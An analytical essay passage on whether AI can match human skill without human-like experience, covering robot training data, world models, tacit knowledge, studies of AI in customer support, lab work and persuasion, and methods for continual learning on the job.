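Robots that handle objects are the hardest case for the argument that machines can reach human competence by a different route. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), Goldberg estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the text and images used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset reported at the time held about one year of data. A robot needs video matched with the exact commands that moved its motors, and the internet has almost none of that. People usually collect this data by teleoperation, steering a robot by remote control as it repeats a task such as folding a towel.

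Goldberg remarks that at this rate a general-purpose robot would be ready in 100,000 years. This would be a poor forecast, because the rate is rising fast. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that one company, Scale AI, collected more than 100,000 hours of data within a year, or over 11 years' worth. In November 2025 the start-up Generalist AI said it had 270,000 hours and was adding 10,000 a week, or nearly 60 years of data per year. Collecting 100,000 years of data would take about 1,700 years at that constant rate, or about 11 years if the rate doubled every year.

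By 2026 Patel was referring to "millions of hours" of demonstrations. Even one million hours is 114 years, which would have cut the gap from 100,000-fold to less than 1,000-fold. Nobody knows how much of the remaining gap matters, because a year of reading and a year of folding towels are different kinds of experience.

Some results suggest that a robot needs much less if it can also learn from other data. Physical Intelligence, another start-up, reported in 2025 that a robot controlled by its model π0.5 could clean kitchens and bedrooms in homes it had never seen. The training data included only about 400 hours from robots moving around homes, along with recordings of other robots and material from the web. The robot did better in new homes when its training covered more homes. With about 100 homes, it performed nearly as well as a model trained in the test home itself.

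Still, Patel observes that robots cannot yet do complex, open-ended tasks, whereas a person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm remotely within hours. The arms can evidently do much more than their software makes them do.

Simulation gave AlphaGo Zero its millions of games, but it helps less with teaching robots to handle objects. Goldberg says it works well for robots that walk, fly or do backflips. Gripping something depends on tiny changes in contact, friction and the shape of soft materials, which are very hard to measure or model. An error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, much of it showing people cooking and folding laundry, but researchers can't reliably recover precise finger movements from flat images.

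Goldberg would instead use conventional engineering to make robots good enough for narrow jobs, then collect data while they work. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years by sorting more than 100 million packages. He has a financial interest in this approach, but the machines exist and drop a package only a few times an hour. Their 22 years of data far exceed the one-year dataset in his own comparison, but they come from one kind of job, which shows that the number of hours is a poor measure of a dataset without variety.

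### Learning a simulator from video

LeCun, whose estimates of what a four-year-old has seen started much of this debate, proposes that machines learn mostly by watching. His programme depends on world models, which predict what will happen next, including the results of actions the machine might take. A model that predicts every pixel of a video wastes computation on details such as the movement of each leaf on a tree. LeCun's Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA) is meant to avoid this by predicting a compressed description instead.

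An encoder, f, turns the present scene x into a list of numbers, f(x), and does the same for the later scene y. A predictor, g, takes f(x) and the action a, and training reduces the distance between the predicted description and the real one:

‖g(f(x), a) − f(y)‖

The encoder can ignore the leaves, because including them would only make prediction harder. It could also reduce the prediction error to zero by giving every scene the same description, so designers have to add a safeguard against that. To choose an action, the machine encodes a picture of its goal and predicts the results of many possible actions. It takes the action that should bring it closest to the goal, then repeats the process.

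LeCun's former colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of internet video, then from fewer than 62 hours of robot recordings. It guided robot arms in laboratories that did not appear in the recordings, and the arms picked up unfamiliar objects and put them down elsewhere in 65% to 80% of attempts.

Sixty-two hours is close to what Florida requires of a learner driver, and in both cases the practice builds on a lot of earlier watching. This is probably the best sign that richer experience could reduce the practice a robot needs. But moving a cup is much easier than driving a car, and Transformer notes that planning with world models is so far limited to fairly short, specific tasks. A learned world model is also a simulator, so it may have the problem Goldberg describes. If its description leaves out the friction that keeps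 a glass from slipping, the robot's plan will fail.

AMI Labs, LeCun's company, aims to build world models that work across many kinds of action. Advocates hope such models could eventually predict cause and effect in office work such as launching a product in a new market, where a worker has to break a vague goal into steps. That would go well beyond anything V-JEPA 2 has done.

### Does AGI need hands?

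The usual definitions of AGI do not require physical skill, though Hugh-Jones's "economic AGI" does. Under the usual ones, a machine could qualify even if robots still struggled with laundry, so the shortage of robot data is not in itself a reason to expect AGI to arrive late.

However, cognitive and physical work are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. A person can operate a robot arm remotely from a desk, with a screen and a controller. If AGI must do whatever a person can do through a computer, it must also be able to operate a robot, which current systems learn to do much more slowly than people. A definition can still exclude this task, but the machine's lack of a body wouldn't justify excluding it.

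### Where a different route has worked

Machines that learn differently from humans have progressed furthest in activities where practice is easy to repeat, a clear score shows whether an attempt succeeded, and a simulator closely matches the real activity.

| Activity | Cheap repetition | Clear score | Faithful simulator | Level reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Yes | Yes | Yes, the rules are enough | Far above the best people, with gaps |
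| StarCraft II | Yes | Yes | Yes, the game itself | Above 99.8% of ranked players, after imitating people |
| Driving | In simulation, but not on roads | Partly | Partly | Fewer crashes than people in selected cities |
| Handling objects | No | For simple tasks | Not for contact | Short or narrow tasks |

Driving has no score as clear as winning a game. By Waymo's benchmark, human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. Neither a person nor a machine could learn to drive from such rare events, so developers need other signs of bad driving, such as near misses. Simulation is probably more useful for driving than for housework because a well-driven car touches only the road, whereas a robot loading a dishwasher is touching something nearly all the time.

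One condition can partly make up for the lack of another. Ambi's robots can do without a perfect simulator because dropping a package does little damage and a person can step in. Early self-driving cars practised on real roads because a human driver could take over. This works less well when a failure does serious damage or its consequences take years to appear.

The three conditions also hold for much work outside robotics and games. A model can write a program, run it in an isolated copy of the system, check whether it passes a set of tests, and repeat this thousands of times. Nothing a programmer learns in childhood obviously contributes to that process. But for most skills, a model has to copy people, as AlphaStar did, before it succeeds often enough to learn from its own attempts.

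## Can a machine acquire skills that people cannot put into words?

A model that starts by copying people needs a record of what they do. StarCraft II records every click, but a manager who expects her project to slip can't fully explain how she knows. In 1966 the philosopher Michael Polanyi summed up this kind of tacit knowledge as "We can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was driving, which nobody learns by studying the theory of the car. Other people soon turned his observation, which was not about computers, into an argument about what computers can't do.

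### Why rules failed

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made the argument against AI in 1972, when most AI programs consisted of rules that people had written. He claimed, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) summarises it, that human know-how contains something that rules cannot capture. A rule for the manager might start as "Worry if the test results are late", but it would need exceptions for holidays, for teams that always test late, and for a team that always tests late but seems nervous this time. Each exception needs its own exceptions, and the manager can't list them all.

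The economist David Autor calls the problem "Polanyi's paradox". In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth* (Autor, 2014), he explains that before a computer can do a task, a programmer must fully understand the steps and write them down. Programmers can do this for running a payroll or alphabetising names, but not for developing a hypothesis or organising a closet, at which he thought computers were often worse than preschool children. Autor also cites an estimate that the cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand. Computers still struggled with these tasks in 2014 despite that fall, which suggests that the cost of computing was not the only obstacle.

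So the argument against hand-written rules was strong. Programming a task required somebody to state the rules, and for tacit skills nobody could.

Autor considered two ways around the paradox, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2014). One is to change the environment so that the machine needs less skill. For example, Amazon bought the robot maker Kiva Systems in 2012 and uses its robots in warehouses, which are much more orderly than houses. The other is machine learning, in which a computer infers the rules from examples of what people do. Autor recognised the progress in both. However, he was sceptical about how far they would go, according to an article from the IEET, a think tank.

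### Learning from examples

Machine learning systems can learn a skill from examples, so nobody has to state its rules. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025), a study of a language model used in customer support, gives the example of asking a model for an email that refuses an employee a raise. The model will probably write something professional and conciliatory, although no programmer has told it what "conciliatory" means or when to be conciliatory. It was trained on many emails in which people turned down requests tactfully, even though those people may not have been able to explain tact themselves.

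A little statistics shows what learning from examples still requires. Let y be the number of weeks by which an expert expects a project to slip, and let x be everything about the project that the training data records. Even with unlimited examples, the best prediction a model can make from x is the average of y over all cases with the same x. Its average squared error is then

E[Var(y | x)]

or how much the expert's judgement still varies, on average, between cases that look identical in the data. If x contains everything she relied on, the error can fall to zero, whether or not she could have named any of it. If she relied on an engineer's embarrassed look and the data contains only task logs, some error will remain however many logs the model reads. But the embarrassed engineer may also have been closing fewer tasks, in which case the logs contain part of what his face told her.

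A system that learns is therefore limited less by Polanyi's paradox and more by missing records. Brookings' *Why gen AI can't fully replace us (for now)* argues that generative AI cannot capture tacit knowledge because it is built from documented data. This conflates records of what people know with records of what they do. A transcript can show what a good negotiator said even if nobody ever documented why. The argument holds only where both kinds of record are missing.

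*Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) raises the possibility that some knowledge is tacit because it cannot be written down, not because there is too much of it. If so, better recording tools would never make it explicit. But a model can learn from examples without explicit knowledge, and as the paper's title suggests, abilities that can't be put into words may be the ones that make language models useful.

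Philosophers also disagree about whether a model that behaves skilfully has tacit knowledge. Budding's *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (2025) argues that it can, using the philosopher Martin Davies's definition of tacit knowledge as rules that a system represents implicitly and that cause its behaviour. Davies himself denied that neural networks have it. The disagreement matters in practice because a model that has learned the rule behind its examples should cope with a new kind of case, while one that has learned a coincidental pattern will probably fail.

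### Knowledge that leaves few traces

The sociologist Harry Collins divides tacit knowledge into three kinds, and they leave quite different traces.

Some tacit knowledge could be put into words, but people keep it secret, assume that everyone knows it, or don't realise that it matters. An essay on the blog Nintil retells a case that Collins studied, in which Western physicists could not reproduce Soviet measurements of sapphire. The measurements depended on greasing a fine thread, which one Russian physicist did by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. A group in Glasgow adopted the ear method and found that only some people had suitable skin. A model that had read every published paper on sapphire would presumably have missed the greasing technique too, but one sentence would have been enough to explain it.

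Collins suggested that scientists report how many attempts a measurement took, so that readers would at least know when to expect trouble. That would not have helped with Fogbank, a material for nuclear weapons. Its makers had the original instructions and could talk to people from the original project, but producing it again still took years and millions of dollars, because success had depended on an impurity that nobody on the original team knew about.

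A second kind is bodily, such as riding a bicycle. Collins thinks physics can in principle explain this skill completely, and that people could ride by following the explanation if they could calculate fast enough. A computer can, so bodily knowledge is no barrier in principle. The practical difficulty is that the body's part in a skill often leaves no record. *Nintil* points out that a video of someone cooking can teach a viewer what "done" looks like, but a video of someone meditating teaches very little. A video of someone gripping a wet glass is in between, because it shows the fingers but not how hard they press.

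The third kind belongs to a community, and Collins considers it the real obstacle. In 1990 he argued that rule-based expert systems could not hold knowledge that depends on social practice. He made a similar case against deep learning in 2018, arguing that it recognises patterns from past cases well but does not acquire social understanding. *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* also describes a 2026 paper by Collins and Thorne on how scientists decide which papers to take seriously. Collins and Thorne say that scientists learn this by talking within small, closed groups of experts, which language models cannot currently access. They attribute much of the models' apparent progress to people writing down what they used to say aloud, and therefore credit the intelligence to those people.

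The first claim is plausible, but it is about access to the experts' conversations. If the experts recorded them, a model could learn from them, and some of the experts' judgements already show up in which papers they cite or try to replicate. The second claim is about who deserves the credit, which has little to do with whether a machine can do the work. But it does imply that models may fall behind when a community, even a single workplace, changes its mind and nobody writes down the change.

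### Customer support

The study by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond is the best direct evidence that a model can learn tacit skills from records of people's work. A large software company gave its support agents an assistant that suggested replies during text chats with customers. The assistant's developers had trained a version of GPT on past conversations, each labelled with its outcome and whether the agent was a top performer. Good agents ask clarifying questions, calm customers down and explain technical matters simply, all of which are hard to reduce to rules.

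The company introduced the assistant gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who did not yet. Their data covered 5,172 agents and about three million chats. The assistant increased the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average, and by about 30% among less skilled and less experienced agents. Agents with the assistant who were two months into the job did as well as agents without it who had been there for more than six months. The most experienced and skilled agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their work fell slightly.

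We would expect this pattern if the assistant was passing on what the best agents do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found suggestive evidence that weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones. During outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they had it, so they seem to have learned from it. But the assistant also sent agents links to technical documents, so some of the gain may have come from finding the right page faster.

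The study therefore tests tacit skill, but not whether a machine can work alone, because the agents could edit or ignore every suggestion. The assistant also made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation. It helped most with moderately rare problems, which any one agent seldom sees but which come up often enough across the company for a model to learn from.

Text chat is also an especially favourable setting for a model to learn these skills. A human agent can't see the customer's face or hear her voice, so nearly everything he knows about her mood is in the transcript the model learns from.

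### Laboratory work

Laboratory work is a much less favourable case, and it shows the difference between answering questions about a skill and having it. The Virology Capabilities Test (2025) asks about laboratory methods and how to work out why an experiment has failed. Human experts scored 21.1% on its text-only questions. According to the developer's own *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 52%, tying for third place among 13 models. Textbooks often omit practical troubleshooting, so the scores suggest that a fair amount of knowledge that was merely unsaid, rather than impossible to put into words, has been written down. But the test measures only answers, and a model without hands can correctly identify a mistake in an experiment without being able to carry out the experiment properly.

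In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such answers help beginners do laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading language models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions and attempt five laboratory tasks as often as they liked. They received instruction only in safety and in using language models.

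On the main measure, four people with the models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with the models and 19% without them. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. When they pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, but the 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models may have helped a lot or done slight harm. People with the models did tend to get further, with a larger share of them reaching each of 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked.

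The group with only the internet and the group that also had language models both rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That fits the idea that bodily skills are easier to show than to describe. But another result suggests that such skills need less personal teaching than people think. The researchers had expected one task to be hard to learn without a mentor, yet 55% of the internet-only group and 69% of the group with models succeeded at it.

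In the trial, novices did the hands-on work and the models only gave advice. A participant could fail because the model gave bad advice, which happened often on one task, or because she asked the wrong question or carried out good advice badly. Spending more time with the models did not predict success on the one task where the researchers checked. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner. It provides little evidence about whether a machine with its own hands could learn the work. Newer models may also be better teachers.

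### Persuasion

Persuasion seems to depend heavily on reading people, which the manager has practised since infancy. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared language models with several kinds of human persuader. Participants in Britain rated a political proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or a model without being told which, then rated it again. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change after a non-political chat.

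The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically had about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The debaters chose the topics and had an average of eight paid hours to research them. The best persuaders could win £1,000.

| Persuader | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people recruited online | None | 4.7 |
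| Professional canvassers | Seven days' notice of the topics | 6.9 |
| Top performers in an online persuasion tournament | Three hours of live practice | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | About eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours, partly spent practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| Language models | A prompt telling them to provide information | About 13 |

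The models relied mainly on volume. They wrote an average of 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. The models made about 37 checkable claims in each conversation. When the researchers limited the models to human reply length and speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

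In another experiment, people talked to a model or to one of 18 canvassers and could then give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with an unrelated chat, talking to the model increased the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a canvasser increased it by less than 7 pence.

Of the four studies, this one tests a machine's own skill most directly, because the model did the persuading and the researchers measured the effect on people. Producing 37 claims in one conversation is partly a different skill from a good persuader's intuition, but the limited models still did as well as coached debaters with, on average, nearly nine years of competitive experience. Human persuaders who said they relied mostly on stories, shared values or listening were also no more persuasive than those who relied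 on facts.

The experiments still left out much of what people can do. Everyone communicated by text with strangers, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces, and nobody could draw on an existing relationship. A sales director who has known her clients for 20 years may well have skills that this study could not measure. The models' effect on opinions also shrank, from 12.9 points to 1.9 in a follow-up survey five to ten months later, though the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

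### One field at a time?

Hugh-Jones accepts that models can learn tacit skills, including some from text. In his newsletter Wyclif's Dust, he observes that anyone who reads an internet forum for long enough gets a feel for its culture without being able to describe it. But he doubts that these skills carry over from one field to another, such as from law to medicine.

He thinks pretraining has given people the wrong idea about this. The internet covers almost every subject, so training a model on more text improved it at many things at once. No similar source provides practice in almost every skill. People spend years specialising because their skills transfer poorly, and he expects models to have the same problem.

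The market for expert-made training examples is some evidence for his view. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes job listings from Mercor and Surge, which supply such examples to AI developers. The companies seek lawyers to write realistic securities filings, consultants to write market research, and specialists to turn old documents into polished Word files. The experts also explain their reasoning and write rubrics for marking a model's attempts. If the lawyers' examples also taught models to format documents, developers would have less reason to buy both kinds. Patel puts the industry's revenue at billions of dollars a year and expects it to reach tens of billions soon, but he doesn't give a source for these figures.

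Still, this spending shows only that transfer is incomplete. A developer that sells to law firms might pay for legal examples even if its model had already learned most of what they cover, because the few remaining mistakes can be expensive.

In three cases, however, broad training seems to have reduced how much a model needed to learn about a particular job. Hackenburg and colleagues gave general-purpose models only instructions, and the models out-persuaded every group of people. The researchers did not train them on persuasive conversations, though the models' developers may have. The support assistant also began as a general language model, and the cleaning robot described earlier needed relatively few recordings from homes because it also learned from other data.

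These examples do not answer Hugh-Jones's question about the lawyer and the doctor, because they show transfer from very broad training to a single skill, much as a child's general knowledge helps her in any later job. Transfer from one specialism to another could still be poor. Hugh-Jones infers this from the way people specialise, but does not measure it in models.

Even if he is right, developers don't have to take the fields one at a time. A person can't spend the same years training as both a lawyer and a doctor, but a developer can hire lawyers and doctors in the same week and train one model on the work of both. Skills also spread quickly between models. Patel cites an estimate that openly available models are only about four months behind the best private ones, and he thinks this is because developers can train a new model on the answers of an existing one. If so, developers have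 to collect the hard-to-get examples for each field only once.

Paying experts to write examples works best when the skill shows in the finished product. A lawyer can write an excellent contract without explaining how she does it, and a model can learn from the contract. The manager's skill is harder to buy. A developer could hire her to invent a status meeting for a project that will finish a month late, but she would have to describe the signs of the delay, which she can't do. A video of a real meeting, paired with the project's completion date, would avoid the problem if her firm had kept one and was willing to share it.

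## What if the experience a job requires cannot be collected in advance?

Suppose the manager's firm hands over everything it has, including its task logs, its emails and a video of every status meeting. A model trained on all of it would still lack information about anything that happened after its training ended. It would not know that the reliable supplier got a new owner last month, or that the client who signed yesterday hates surprises. The firm could not have collected these facts in time for training, however much it spent.

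This version of the argument starts from the premise that some of the experience a job requires is local (how one firm works), recent (what happened last week) or unrepeatable (one election campaign), so a developer can't collect it before the machine starts work. The replies so far are less effective against this version than against the others, because it doesn't depend on unconscious knowledge or on how many bytes reach the eye. A newly hired person also lacks this experience but picks it up on the job, so the argument depends on whether a machine can do the same.

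### Feedback that does not last

Patel made this argument in an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). He had probably spent over a hundred hours trying to get models to tidy up transcripts, choose clips and help him write. These were short, text-in, text-out tasks that ought to suit a language model, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. His main complaint was that the models never improved. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what his audience liked, but with a model he could only rewrite the instructions.

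He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt. As soon as a student makes a mistake, the teacher sends her away and writes down what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker without having practiced, so nobody learns to play, however good the notes become.

The saxophone comparison somewhat understates what models can do. The next student has never held a saxophone, whereas a model starts every session with the general skill it gained in training, so a note such as "take the bridge slower" can help it as it would help someone who already plays. Patel also reports that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a bad paragraph and bluntly told the model why, its next suggestions could be good, but it lost what it had learned about his taste when the session ended.

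He concluded that if AI progress stopped there, less than a quarter of white-collar employment would disappear, even if companies collected more data on those jobs. He also gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a person does, so he thinks the problem causes a delay.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of this in a reply on the same site, but he did not think machines need a different kind of learning. He guessed that people at work mostly notice when something has gone well or badly and adjust, which is roughly what reinforcement learning does. Machines judge their own work less reliably and learn less from each correction, but he considered both differences matters of degree. He also doubted that a lack of on-the-job learning was usually what held models back. In 2025 they failed to match software engineers who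 had only three hours, too little time to learn much about a firm.

### A new employee's first six months

Suppose the manager hires a project coordinator. In her first week she reads the handbook and the files on old projects, which a model could also have read. In her second month a supplier delivers late twice, and she starts adding two weeks to his estimates. In her fourth month the firm changes its software so that a task is marked "closed" when somebody has checked it, instead of when somebody has finished it, and she has to read the logs differently. By her sixth month her meetings are shorter and people leave them knowing what to do, though she couldn't say exactly what she changed.

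So she has learned a fact, adjusted to a change and acquired a skill. A developer who wanted a model to do the same could change its weights, keep a record of the whole six months in its context, or have it write notes.

### Why new training overwrites old skills

The obvious approach is to keep training the model on what happens at work, but training on new material tends to damage its existing abilities, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, researchers first saw this in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, and some evidence suggests that larger language models forget more.

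A model with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. Suppose the model predicts a project's delay in weeks by adding w₁ if the project uses the supplier and w₂ if it runs over Christmas. Past projects with the supplier slipped by two weeks, so w₁ is 2, and w₂ is still 0. Then a project that uses the supplier and runs over Christmas slips by five weeks. Both weights contributed to the wrong prediction, so training raises both equally until they add up to 5:

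w₁ = 2 + 1.5 = 3.5

w₂ = 0 + 1.5 = 1.5

The model now gets the Christmas project right, but it predicts a delay of 3.5 weeks instead of 2 for an ordinary project with the supplier. Setting w₁ to 2 and w₂ to 3 would have fitted both cases. Training missed that solution because it was reducing only the error on the new project, not the error on the old ones. *A Brief Introduction to Continual Learning* describes the general trade-off, which is that a network must change to learn, but forgets what it learned earlier if it changes too easily.

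Replaying old examples alongside the new one would fix the two-weight model. But a computer scientist interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Challenging AI to Learn Better* finds replay unsatisfying because the network has to store something about every concept it has learned, whereas people seem to replay only fairly recent experience.

Another remedy is to let some weights change more slowly than others. If w₁ could barely change, almost the whole correction would go to w₂, and the model would end up close to the right answer. But it is hard to know which weights to slow down. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 interview, Sutton calls forgetting "totally curable" and proposes that a network learn a separate step size for every weight. He would also keep adding new units with random weights, because ordinary training gradually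 uses up the variety that a network starts with.

His co-founder and former student Khurram Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from scratch in this way, because existing models never learned the step sizes. The two hope to get the method working well in the next couple of years, so for large models it is still a proposal. Theory is also at an early stage. Shan, Li and Sompolinsky (2026) wrote in *Order parameters and phase transitions of continual learning in deep neural networks* that the field lacked theoretical insight into when and why continual learning fails, and offered a theory for deep, wide networks.

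Companies often avoid the problem by freezing the model and training a small set of extra weights on top, a technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. Transformer compares it to putting a sticky note in a cookbook. Each set takes up about as much memory as a short phone video, so the coordinator's firm could easily have its own. The technique works for small updates, but it is poorly suited to teaching a model a very different subject.

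### Retraining on what users do

Some products already learn from use. Javed's example is the code editor Cursor, whose autocomplete model gets regular updates based on what its users do. As he understands it, the company collects a large batch of this data before each update, because updating on a single example would damage what the model has already learned.

The coordinator's skill at keeping meetings short might spread this way, since thousands of firms hold meetings and many would produce similar evidence. Her knowledge of her supplier would spread less well, because he appears in only one firm's data and would barely affect a batch from all of them. Javed complains that he would have to "fight with 100,000 other people" to teach such a model anything specific. Transformer also points out that if a model updated after every piece of feedback, malicious users could easily teach it to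 be racist.

Updating a model more often would help with recent events. In *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, developers fine-tune a model every week, and eventually every day, on new data that increasingly comes from its own work. In another reply to Patel's 2025 essay, one of the scenario's writers admits that this is "janky" but expects something more elegant to replace it within months, because by then AI would be speeding up AI research.

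### Could six months fit in the context?

Optimists think a model's weights may not need to change. Patel sets out their case in a June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast, *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. On this view, the important thing is how well a model learns within a session, which has been improving. People often say a new employee is no net help for six months or more. If those six months of experience fitted into the model's context (the text and other material it can use at one time), the model could do the job with its weights unchanged.

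In-context learning avoids catastrophic forgetting because it adds information without replacing any. For each token i in the context, a language model stores two lists of numbers, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To produce the next token, it computes a query q and takes a weighted average of the values:

output = Σ aᵢvᵢ, where aᵢ = e^(q·kᵢ) ÷ Σ e^(q·kⱼ)

A token gets a large share of the average if its key matches the query. (Real models do this many times in parallel in every layer, and usually rescale q·k first.) When the supplier is late, the email about it adds keys and values, and a query from a later question about delivery dates can match those keys. The model keeps its earlier skills because its weights haven't changed.

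At 40 hours a week, the coordinator works about 1,040 hours in her six months. At Patel's 2,000 words an hour, that is about 2.1 million words, or 2.8 million tokens. Transformer puts the longest context windows at 1 to 2 million tokens, so the words alone would nearly fit. What she sees would take up far more room. Patel's lowest estimate for all the senses is roughly 30 tokens a second, or 112 million tokens over the six months, which is 56 times what the largest of those windows holds.

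Storing a long context also takes a lot of memory. If a model has 80 layers and stores 1,024 numbers for each key and 1,024 for each value in every layer, at two bytes a number, it needs 328 kilobytes per token of context. For one employee at one firm, 2.8 million tokens would take up about 900 gigabytes, and the total keeps growing as long as she works there.

A longer context may also make a model less reliable. Patel quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as telling him that quality can fall when a company trains a model on short contexts and then serves it with long ones. Patel infers that skill at short tasks doesn't automatically carry over to long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into Amodei's remark.

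Researchers are trying to shrink the record. Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025) describes training a much smaller set of keys and values to stand in for a long document. The training takes extra computation beforehand, but this is worthwhile if many people will ask about the same document, such as a firm's handbook. A method from NVIDIA goes further and briefly continues training the model on the context, which compresses the context into the weights. Earlier training prepares the model for this, and the computation per token stays constant however long the context gets. If methods like these work on months of experience, the dispute over whether learning belongs in the weights or in the context will matter much less.

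### Written notes

The easiest method is for the model to keep notes, much as the coordinator might keep a diary. In compaction, the software summarises a long session and the model carries on from the summary. Patel finds that the coding assistant Claude Code often undoes an improvement that he and the model worked hard on, because the summary left out the reason for it. He expects summaries to do worse in work that depends less on text than programming does. The coordinator might write "add two weeks for the supplier" in her summary without noting that the delays began when the supplier lost a driver. She would then have no reason to revisit the rule after the supplier hired another.

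Models also apply notes where they don't belong. According to *When Memories Get Good*, the model Kimi K2.5 kept bringing up an irrelevant note about apples because it was at the start of the context, while Claude ignored it. The essay predicts that models will get better at using notes and that this unglamorous sort of continual learning will become quite useful over 2026 and 2027.

| Method | The late supplier | The new meaning of "closed" | Running better meetings | Main weakness |
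|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all users' data | Poor, one firm's facts hardly affect the batch | Poor, for the same reason | Good, if other firms supply similar evidence | Too general |
| Extra weights for one firm | Good | Good after another round of training | Possible for small improvements | Handles only small changes |
| Everything in the context | Good | Good, if the model gives the later information priority | Partial | Grows every day |
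| Written notes | Good | Good, if the model corrects the old note | Poor, where she can't say what she changed | Drops reasons and details |

The ratings are rough judgements, but they suggest that existing methods handle the coordinator's facts fairly well and her unspoken skill less well. A firm could combine these methods, for example by keeping notes on suppliers while the developer improves everyone's meetings. The combination would still not cover a skill that only one firm needs and nobody can describe.

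### Experience that happens only once

Patel raises a different difficulty in his 2026 essay, which is that practice has to be repeatable as well as checkable. He thinks this partly explains why models had been slow to learn to use ordinary software, even though it is easy to check whether they ordered the right item. Programming practice is both repeatable and checkable, but a thousand copies of a model can't all practise on the same Amazon checkout page, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them. Developers can build imitation websites, and Patel expects models to get much better at computer use once AI can build these sites itself.

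Nobody can build an imitation of a Senate race in the same way. Patel lists starting a business, winning court cases, trading profitably and helping a candidate get elected as skills that a machine could learn only from the real world. One attempt may take years, and nobody can replay it afterward with a single decision changed to see whether that decision made the difference.

Learning such things from results alone would be hopeless. Suppose a campaign strategy raises a candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 55%, which is a big improvement. A researcher would need about 1,560 campaigns with the strategy and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold.

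However, people don't learn politics from 3,000 elections either. Patel asks what training could make an AI as good at politics as Lyndon Johnson, who won his Senate nomination in 1948 by 87 votes amid accusations of fraud. Johnson can't have learned what he knew by counting wins and losses. He presumably learned it by watching how people reacted to him each day and from what others told him, using an understanding of people he already had. In principle, a model could use all of those sources. The calculation shows that one way of training machines won't work for elections, but a model that learns a lot from each conversation might not need that method.

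Experts in such fields may also be less skilled than they appear. Kahneman and Klein thought trustworthy intuition requires regularity and feedback, and election campaigns offer little of either. A machine as good as a typical campaign manager might therefore need less experience than Patel's examples suggest, though one as good as the best would need more.

Patel grants that developers may not have to train on elections. If a model practises on enough repeatable tasks, it might become so good at learning within a session that it could enter Texas politics in 1948 and work out what to do. He calls this an open empirical question. Even if it worked, he thinks it would be a waste to lose what each copy learned, because 30% to 50% of a laboratory's computing power goes to serving users and currently does almost nothing to improve the model.

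### Can a model learn enough beforehand?

Sutton and Javed's "big world hypothesis" offers a general reason to think that no amount of training beforehand will be enough. Amii (2023), an AI institute in Alberta, summarised an early version when Javed gave a talk on it. According to the summary, for many problems the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent, so the agent can't represent the best course of action. It has to use an approximation suited to the part of the world it is in, and keep revising that approximation as it moves on.

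In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton said the hypothesis is obviously true because the world contains many other agents. He wanted to know what his interviewers were thinking, and he could not have learned that from synthetic data. One of them objected that newer self-driving companies train their cars mostly in simulation. Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting those simulators against the real world, and asked why the machine shouldn't build and correct its own simulator.

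*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that Javed and Sutton expect their hypothesis to hold even as computers get faster, partly because more computing power also lets machines sense the world in finer detail. It contrasts their hypothesis with the "platonic representation hypothesis" of Huh and colleagues. If Huh and colleagues are right, training in ever more varied simulated worlds should lead a model towards the underlying process that generates reality, and the model could then act in the real world without further learning.

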